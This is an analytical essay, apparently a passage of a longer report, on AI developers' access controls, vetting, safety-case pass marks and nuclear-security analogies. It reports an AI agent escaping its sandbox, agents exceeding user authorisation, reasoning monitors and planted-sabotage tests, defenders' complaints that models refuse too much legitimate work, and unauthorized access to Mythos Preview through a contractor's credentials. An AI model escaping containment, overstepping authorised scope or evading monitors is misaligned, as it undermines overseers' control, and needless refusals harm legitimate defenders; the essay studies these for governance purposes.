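Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule in September, less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Eligible customers can now use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, while Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the exception is mainly for a customer's internal business applications, and that real-time classifiers still apply. An employee of a known firm is a smaller risk than an anonymous user,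 so the exception is defensible. But Anthropic had justified the rule by arguing that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For exempted customers, it now relies on real-time classifiers more than it thought wise in June.

### Cloud platforms and other companies' products

Customers can also reach Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic applies the same data and access policies on all of these platforms, and its real-time classifiers cover all traffic. Applying the same policies to resellers is right, since an attacker will look for the route with the weakest checks. The safeguards also have to work in practice on every platform, and Anthropic was slow to notice when its filters lapsed for contractors.

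OpenAI also lets approved partners build its cybersecurity models into their own products and managed services. According to OpenAI, a partner applies for the level of access it needs and then uses the models in its work for customers. OpenAI checks the partner, but the safeguard also depends on how well the partner knows its own customers.

### Internal use and published weights

Staff often use a model weeks before customers do. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely. The model has strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic was worried that it might damage internal systems. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model in early April.

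OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra and limits who can access them. Staff can stop the work when monitors raise an alert. OpenAI also required the model to pass alignment tests and restricted its use before making it more widely available as a coding agent. Misuse is less of a worry with employees than on a public website, because employees are known and accountable, but misaligned action is more of a worry because the model works beside the code and computers that OpenAI uses to build and contain its successors.

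A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the same access a thief would gain by stealing them, and can never withdraw it. The developer must therefore argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to matter even without safeguards, or that it adds little to what rivals have already made available.

Open releases also limit what other developers can achieve by restricting access. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, a restricted release mostly gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

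### OpenAI's trusted access programmes

OpenAI runs separate programmes for cybersecurity (called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak) and biology. In August 2026 it divided Daybreak into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models, with safeguards adjusted for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and testing repairs. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security research and simulated attacks.

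Astra will do far more security work through Daybreak Blue than through ordinary access. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra has to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small working attacks that show a flaw is real. It completes 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Blue. For cyber red-teaming, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, the figure rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue, Astra also completes all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

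Defenders need these exploits to decide which of many suspected flaws to fix first, but attackers also need them to break in. Since the underlying model is the same, nearly all of the increase comes from relaxing the safeguards. OpenAI's case for this kind of work therefore relies on trust and monitoring instead of refusals.

Even with Blue access, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of what OpenAI calls "arbitrary cyber requests". The name is misleading, because the test consists of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, bypassing logins, or gaining more control over a system than an account allows, rather than a random sample of security questions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

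The low figure is good evidence that Blue users can't simply ask for a complete attack, but weaker evidence that they can't assemble one. In its threat analysis, OpenAI warns that a user can combine "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts and tools into something harmful. Blue users can already have the model find flaws and write many exploits, which are most of the parts of an attack. OpenAI also notes that the exploit scores it published for Astra, including 100% on one benchmark, reflect Blue access.

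Monitoring is therefore an important part of the case for Blue. In August, OpenAI said that Blue removed the system-level screening from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. It first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with its full production cyber safeguards in place, and promised that trusted access would not remove monitoring or unlock the highest-risk kinds of help.

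The rollout was also gradual. A small group of testers, including the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, got the advanced cyber abilities first, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Astra itself went first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

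### What users have to prove

OpenAI checks the identity of Daybreak applicants, requires legal attestations and restricts what they may use the models for. Individual members must turn on Advanced Account Security to use Blue; without it, they get ordinary access. Since 1 September, all individual Daybreak accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI is taking further steps to restrict access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries.

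On the API, approval for Blue covers only one person or service, project, model and product, and Red needs a separate approval. The strictest rules apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical and introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Before using the model, a customer must list the network addresses it will connect from. Someone who steals a password would also need the physical key to use an individual account, or access to a listed network to use GPT-6 Cyber.

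These checks do little to prevent misaligned action, because an honest user's agent can still go beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry more risk of both misuse and misalignment. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, but also advises API customers to check each sensitive action against what they have authorised, keep logs, and block the action if no reviewer is available. OpenAI can verify a customer's identity much more easily than it can check whether the customer follows this advice.

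Trusted Access for Biology Research is open only to organisations. OpenAI reviews the institution and its intended use, then allows some help that its monitors would normally block, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. It still blocks the highest-risk requests. Limiting the programme to organisations makes sense in biology, where most legitimate researchers work in an institution's laboratory. Many security researchers work alone, so the same rule would shut a lot of useful people out of Daybreak.

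### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview much more tightly after its tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April 2026 it gave the model to a small group of organisations for defensive work and did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the other launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

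Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June from over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic selected organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It was therefore selecting mainly for how much harm a defender could prevent.

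A footnote in the Mythos Preview system card states that Anthropic's decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic rated the catastrophic risks that the policy does cover as low. OpenAI, by contrast, used its restrictions on Astra as part of its argument that the safeguards met its framework.

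Anthropic was more careful than its policy required when it chose to restrict access, but the policy also gave no test for when to end the restriction. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release of "Mythos-level capabilities" would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, it publicly released Fable 5, which was built on an even more capable model.

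The two decisions are consistent if Fable's safeguards reliably block the cyber abilities, because the public then doesn't get them. But protection then depends entirely on those safeguards, which must also withstand jailbreaks. By September, both companies had settled on giving vetted defenders a version that helps with cyber requests and the public one that refuses them.

Limited release also gives developers less evidence about how well a model's safeguards work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would base its bounty programme and its search for circulating jailbreaks on its generally available models. Restricting access reduced the number of people who could attack the model, but also the number who could find and report its weaknesses.

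### How far can vetting be trusted?

Vetting excludes most people with bad intentions and makes anyone it admits easier to hold responsible. A hospital's security team is much less likely than an anonymous user to attack a power grid. Its members have signed legal statements under their own names and could lose their jobs for misuse. The developer also has far fewer users to monitor, so it can watch each one more closely.

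A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with that person's credentials. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they then guessed the model's location using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices.

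The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. But the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic's checks on its Glasswing partners did not prevent the leak, which came through a supplier. A hardware key would not have stopped it either if the contractor was willing to share access.

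OpenAI includes "compromised trusted identities" in its list of threats to Astra, so it doesn't assume that vetted accounts are safe. The risk of a compromised account also grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each organisation had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a stolen login or a hostile insider, a programme with 200 organisations would have about an 18% chance of at least one case a year, and a programme with 200,000 would have about 200 cases a year. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, developers would have to combine vetting with monitoring that can detect misuse of trusted accounts.

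Vetting also tends to favour large organisations. The first Glasswing partners were mostly giant companies that already had some of the world's best security teams, while a small water company may have nobody to fill in the application. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that even defenders with access to AI tools complain that the models refuse too much of their work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI conceded its limits on Astra would also stop some legitimate efforts to fix vulnerabilities.

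Both companies have tried to answer this objection. Anthropic's June expansion brought in utilities and healthcare, and the company offers a separate security product that uses its public models. OpenAI lets individuals apply to Daybreak. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who defend essential services. The training and support may matter more than the access. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws that models find, and a small organisation is unlikely to have staff for that.

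OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune reports that the company regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI therefore decides which applicants are trustworthy and earns money when it approves them. It also learns about its mistakes mainly through its own monitoring, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was expanding the programme because the safeguards had improved or because demand had grown.

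## Should the pass mark be set before the finding or after it?

Outsiders could tell more easily whether commercial interest had influenced OpenAI's judgment of its safeguards if the company had written down, before it had a model to sell, what result would count as good enough.

A developer can set three things in advance: the capability threshold, the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold, and the acceptance criterion, the pass mark that the safeguards or the remaining risk must meet. In the invented case of the novice and the pathogen, the developer had a threshold ("meaningful" help to a novice) and a set of safeguards, but no acceptance criterion. It could have required, for example, that red-teamers find no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours, or that fewer than one successful attack be expected every fifty years.

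### What the frameworks settle early

Developers usually set the thresholds early, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to name them. Thresholds can still change, and Anthropic has rewritten two of its own since February 2026. Lists of safeguards are less complete. OpenAI has a list for security but not for misuse, and it listed no safeguards for its Critical level. Anthropic's firmest minimum requirement covers only known chemical and biological weapons.

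Few developers explain beforehand how well a mitigation has to work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to stop deployment or development if a dangerous ability emerges before the "appropriate mitigations" are ready, but such a commitment is vague unless the developer defines "appropriate".

OpenAI comes closest in its procedure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 edition, promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. For each release, the framework requires staff to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must reach. OpenAI published many of Astra's scores but not the full Safeguards Report, so outsiders don't know what result would have stopped the release.

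Protection against theft is a partial exception. RAND's security levels are defined by the kind of thief the defences must withstand, and Williams and Freund describe level 4 as protection against attackers working for a state. A developer that adopts a level has therefore said what its security must achieve, though someone still has to judge whether the security would achieve it.

### The case for deciding early

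Launch pressure is the main reason to set a pass mark early. Suppose the invented developer estimated 0.01 successful attacks a year, and red-teamers then raised the estimate to 0.05. If staff had written down a limit of 0.02, they would have to hold the model back or openly ask the leadership to change the limit. Without a written limit, with customers waiting and everyone aware that the estimate is rough, they might sincerely decide that 0.05 is tolerable, just as they would have accepted 0.01.

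A developer can also choose which test to rely on after seeing the results. Suppose a safeguard is too weak, and each of five independent tests has a 20% chance of missing the weakness. A developer that named one decisive test beforehand would wrongly pass the safeguard 20% of the time. A developer that ran all five would have at least one favourable result to choose 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before it begins to prevent this kind of selection.

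A criterion in words gives weaker protection. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the criterion that attackers be "highly unlikely" to succeed, but the company still judged its safeguards by the easier test of "significant obstacles".

Early criteria also help people outside the company. California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the attorney general could enforce a definite pass mark in the designated framework. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

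Setting the pass mark first also helps engineers, because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic says its first policy led it to treat safeguards as conditions for launching a model, and that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard.

Aircraft makers work to a numerical limit that regulators set long before anyone designs the aircraft. Under American and European rules for large passenger aircraft, a system failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". The regulators' guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour, a figure it derives from accident records. Large aircraft had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in aircraft systems. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic,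 and divided the allowance among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A designer of flight controls therefore knows the target from the start. AI developers can't copy the whole method, because there is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a starting rate. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not setting a number in 2025. Unlike aircraft parts, safeguards also face attackers who look for new ways to defeat them.

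OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A developer could still follow the same order of work as those industries, choosing a tolerable total risk and dividing it among the routes to harm before looking at the evidence. The total would be a value judgment rather than a statistic, but critics could see it.

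### Why early criteria go wrong

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take long series of actions on their own. A pass mark written for a chat program, such as the share of forbidden questions it refuses, would be little use for judging an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's framework also became outdated quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version by August 2026, sixteen months after the last, and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

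A company can also promise something it cannot deliver. RAND's highest security level, 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations in the world. Anthropic quotes RAND's assessment that this is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised level 5 on its own would have to stop indefinitely or break its promise.

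Anthropic encountered another problem in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to its own models, but found that it had a weak case for persuading other companies or governments to act because it was uncertain about the risk. A better pass mark for the safeguards would not have helped, since the doubt was about whether the model had crossed the capability threshold.

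Ambiguous tests also strengthen a company's incentive not to declare that its model has reached a threshold that triggers costly requirements, because the company can decide in good faith that the model hasn't reached it. This is a serious objection to making such requirements automatic. But removing the trigger doesn't remove the incentive, because the company's managers then gain by concluding that their existing safeguards are good enough. Giving the decision to people who don't profit from the release would address the problem more directly than making the decision later.

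Most of these difficulties concern criteria written years ahead. A developer could instead choose its pass mark after it finds the dangerous ability but before it tests the safeguards. By then it knows what the model can do and who might misuse it, but not which pass mark would be convenient. As written, OpenAI's procedure follows roughly this order. If the company also gave its efficacy thresholds to an outside evaluator before testing began, the evaluator could publicly confirm that they hadn't changed without revealing them to attackers. But a pass mark chosen this late cannot guide research on defences that take years to build, so developers would still need longer-term targets for those.

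### What Anthropic gave up in version 3

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it never put a number on "acceptable". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment and reorganised much of the rest. The table draws on the comparison by Williams and Freund.

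| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment | Only if measures keep risk acceptable | Commitment removed |
| Levels specified ahead | Two beyond current abilities | The next one only |
| Security against theft by states | A future commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A "strong argument", recommended to the whole industry |
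| Future safeguards | Start high; lower them if rivals do less | Start lower; raise them if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Public targets | None in this form | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Account of overall risk | One safeguards report, in May 2025 | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic had deliberately left AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) and everything above it largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details as models improved. It considered defining these levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. So the promise it gave up was to meet standards it had mostly not written, and it kept the ASL-3 protections, which were already written and in place.

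Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, explained the reasoning in a long post that Williams and Freund summarise. He acknowledges that moving away from the implied promise to pause is the biggest change. He emphasises how much effort it took to develop and implement the ASL-3 protections, and argues that the highest security levels are not currently possible. Anthropic had hoped governments would hold its rivals to the same standard by the time it had to meet the harder levels, but he thinks sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

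Karnofsky's account of ASL-3 also supports setting the pass mark in advance. Anthropic made a large effort partly because its own policy required it, and the requirement worked where the company could describe the safeguards in detail and afford to build them. The argument for version 3 is therefore strongest for protections that no single company can achieve, such as keeping out a determined state, and weaker for those that are only expensive.

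Williams and Freund were at first mostly unhappy with the change. The promise had made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible sign of danger that might have moved governments and rivals to act. They doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead anyway would cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding transparency. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic because they thought the promise was binding, despite its exceptions, and the company never corrected them.

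They also use Anthropic's own reasoning to criticize it. If the problem is that no company can be careful unless its rivals are too, they think Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. It could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve every model above a certain level of ability.

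They saw the update more favourably once they compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it says it would then have lost its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research there. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its models added. It could also drop the promise and explain why, which they think is the best of the three options. They value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only staff can use, and a new commitment to try to match a rival's safeguards if these are more effective and cost about the same. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow, but they think whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond.

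This is a fair assessment of the choice between keeping the old promise and dropping it. But Williams and Freund themselves suggest less demanding promises, which show that Anthropic had more than those three options. It could have dropped the promise to pause and still published, for each Risk Report, which findings would make it withhold a model.

### What happened after the change

Anthropic has since completed one roadmap goal that had a definite test. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or exceed the combined findings of its bounty participants. It had "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on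 its biological classifiers between April and September.

Anthropic chose the goal's measure and deadline before doing the work, and could have publicly missed it. But Anthropic also wrote and graded the test. The goal also covers how well Anthropic can attack its classifiers, without specifying how well the classifiers must resist. A stronger red team improves the evidence for a release, but developers still have to decide what evidence is good enough.

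At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, gave the length as six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend the pause "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

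Nine months after removing its commitment, Anthropic voluntarily held back a model, which Williams and Freund had thought unlikely even under the old rules. Critics who expected the company never to stop once the promise was gone were too pessimistic. But the pause covers general release, not development, and it ends when Anthropic's leaders feel satisfied. An outsider would have no result to check in January to tell whether the company had done enough. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and Anthropic's policy did not require this pause.

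### Acceptance criteria in European law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to write down their criteria. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer must define "systemic risk tiers" for each large danger its models might pose. The tiers must be based on measurable model capabilities, and the developer may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a particular danger, the developer may use another kind of criterion.

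The developer then has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for safeguards that may work less well than expected. For instance, if a tier began at a score of 80% on some test, a developer whose results might be off by ten points could treat 70% as the threshold. Signatories commit to proceed with development and release only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

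This is close to the commitment that Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy, so the change in February mattered less for models the company sells in Europe than the criticism suggested. As with the voluntary frameworks, the weakness is that developers write their own criteria. Because they may define tiers by capability, they can meet much of the requirement with thresholds they already had. The promise in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to keep the remaining risk within acceptable levels has the form of an acceptance criterion but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The Code adds a regulator, the European Commission, that can ask the developer to justify its method.

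### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Neither a company's own criteria nor European ones bind every competitor, and competition was Anthropic's main reason for retreating. In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the leading developers agree on limits. It had already called on governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop.

The first of the proposal's two parts came on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. If a model gives each correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one quarter on average, its perplexity is 4. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors where the company stands.

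He proposed that developers commit to not crossing a given score until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. He expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

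On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman say that careful companies fall behind without shared rules, and that OpenAI's own pause in September, after an agent escaped its sandbox, came "at a real competitive cost".

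A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the thresholds in existing frameworks, because nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. But the scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its scores. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4, though it predicted the word no better. Developers could correct for this by agreeing to measure per word or per character on the same text.

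The measure also leaves out much of how models improve. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Perplexity covers only the prediction stage. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far more capable in that time, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress. Mowshowitz still thinks the scores are worth publishing, and Pachocki proposed combining them with other measurements.

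Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own scores and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called the measure an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system would have to make up for them. Two leading rivals have now published comparable kinds of data within two weeks, which labs rarely do.

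The larger gap is in the pass mark. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of admitting that there are no limits. That is too harsh about OpenAI's intention, since it gave away commercially useful information to start the discussion, but it is fair to say that no limits bind anyone today.

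To make the milestone usable, developers would need to agree on a standard for monitoring. It might be a minimum share of planted sabotage attempts that monitors must catch, at a tolerable rate of false alarms, in tests that outsiders run on a model near the limit. Until developers agree, a company that reaches the limit will have to decide for itself, after training the model, whether its monitoring is good enough.

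## What does the graded protection of nuclear material offer as a model?

Governments had to decide how much protection was enough for plutonium and enriched uranium long before AI developers faced a similar question. Their system sets the requirements before anyone holds the material. A plant operator can look up its material's category and the protection required, and a national regulator checks that the protection works.

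The system rests on two international documents. One is a treaty, the *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (text published by the Centre for International Law), which binds its member states and mostly covers material in international transport. An amended version also covers nuclear facilities and, according to the European Commission (2006), requires each state to set up a protection regime, a legal framework and a competent authority. The other is INFCIRC/225, a set of recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which published the fifth revision in 2011. The recommendations don't bind states by themselves, but some supply agreements between countries make them binding, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*.

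### Categories by weight

The treaty sorts fresh (unirradiated) material into three categories by type and quantity. Category I is the material that someone could most directly turn into a bomb.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
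| Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | 1 kg to 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The uranium-235 weights count only that isotope, and enrichment raises its share of the uranium. Six kilograms of uranium-235 would be Category I in uranium enriched to 25% and Category III at 15%. At 5% it would fall below the lowest category, because a thief would need an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it. Irradiated fuel can also drop a category while it is too radioactive for a thief to handle easily.

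The thresholds include a safety margin. Category I for plutonium begins at 2 kg, a quarter of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough to make a nuclear explosive.

### What each category requires

Category III material must be stored in an area with controlled access. Category II material must be stored in a protected area, which has a physical barrier, few entrances, and constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices. For Category I, the treaty also requires trustworthiness checks for everyone with access, and guards in close communication with response forces, the armed teams that stop an attack.

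The IAEA recommends keeping Category I material in an inner area within the protected area, and in a hardened room when nobody is using it. Guards should search people and packages on the way in and out. Staff in the inner area should work under constant observation, for example under a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised and knowledgeable people to be present. Constant observation protects against insiders, who are already allowed past the fence.

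For transport, the sender, receiver and carrier must agree in advance on when, where and how responsibility passes between them. Category I shipments also need escorts who constantly watch the material and can call on response forces. The IAEA recommends avoiding regular schedules and limiting how many people know the details. A state may not export material until it has assurances that the shipment will have the required protection. AI developers have no common rule of this kind for the cloud companies that host their models, though each developer can write one into its contracts.

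### Who decides which attacker to plan for?

A lock that stops a burglar may not stop a commando team, so the state writes a description, called the design basis threat, of the attackers that the protection has to defeat. It covers their numbers, skills, weapons and tools, and whether an insider is helping them. The IAEA recommends a design basis threat for Category I material and for facilities where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences.

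The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a general description of the threat that American nuclear plants must defend against. It includes trained attackers who are willing to die, a vehicle bomb, insider help and cyberattacks. The NRC shares the specifics, such as the number of attackers, with plant operators but not the public. AI developers could similarly publish general threat models and give a regulator the details they consider too dangerous to make public.

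American rules also exempt plant operators from protecting a reactor against attack by a foreign state, because the government takes responsibility for that. Anthropic similarly excluded sophisticated and state-backed insiders from the attackers covered by its 2025 Security Standard, but it chose the exclusion itself, and no government agreed to take responsibility for defending against them.

The state has to keep the description up to date as attackers change. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report on meetings between nuclear security experts and AI developers. The participants mostly expected AI models to help attackers choose a weak facility and plan the attack by analysing public records too large for most people to use. Some experts doubted that the newest models add much here, since older software can also search large amounts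 of data.

### Why the guards must arrive in time

The operator designs a system that detects the attackers, delays them and responds. Only the delay that remains after an alarm is useful, because the response force doesn't start moving until then.

Suppose attackers want to steal plutonium from a vault, and armed responders need 360 seconds after an alarm to get into position. Each barrier has an alarm that sounds, if it works, when the attackers start breaking through.

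| Step | Time it takes | Chance of an alarm | Time left when the step begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the fence | 30 s | 50% | 540 s |
| Cross open ground | 60 s | None | 510 s |
| Break through the building's door | 120 s | 90% | 450 s |
| Open the vault | 240 s | 99% | 330 s |
| Take the plutonium and leave | 90 s | None | 90 s |

The responders arrive in time after an alarm at the fence or the door, but 30 seconds late after an alarm at the vault. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of stopping the attackers in time is

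1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.95

The vault's excellent sensor contributes nothing. If the responders reach 95% of attacks in time and win 90% of those fights, the system stops about 86% of attacks (0.95 × 0.9).

Suppose the state revises the design basis threat to include explosives that open the door in 20 seconds. An alarm at the door then leaves responders only 350 seconds, which is too few. Only the fence sensor can now alert them early enough, so their chance of arriving in time falls to 50%. An auditor who scored each sensor separately would miss this drop. The operator could strengthen the vault or station the responders closer.

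The same comparison of times applies to AI safeguards. Clymer and colleagues compared the month a developer needs to correct a failed safeguard with the three months before the risk exceeds its limit. For misaligned action, there may be no time to respond. If an agent deletes a database in one command, even a perfect alarm comes too late, so the developer would have to add a delay, for example by holding irreversible actions until someone approves them.

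### Mock attacks

Calculations like this depend on estimates, so operators test them. For Category I material, the IAEA recommends exercises at least once a year to find out whether the response force would arrive in time. These can be force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to get past the real defences. In the United States, the NRC must run such exercises at each nuclear power plant at least every three years.

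Protections that look adequate on paper can fail in practice. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 weapons site in Tennessee and reached the building where the US government stores highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that staff had left important security equipment unrepaired and responded badly to the alarms. Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' filters was a similar failure. A mock attack might have exposed it, because mock attackers can start from any entry point.

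### RAND's levels for stolen weights

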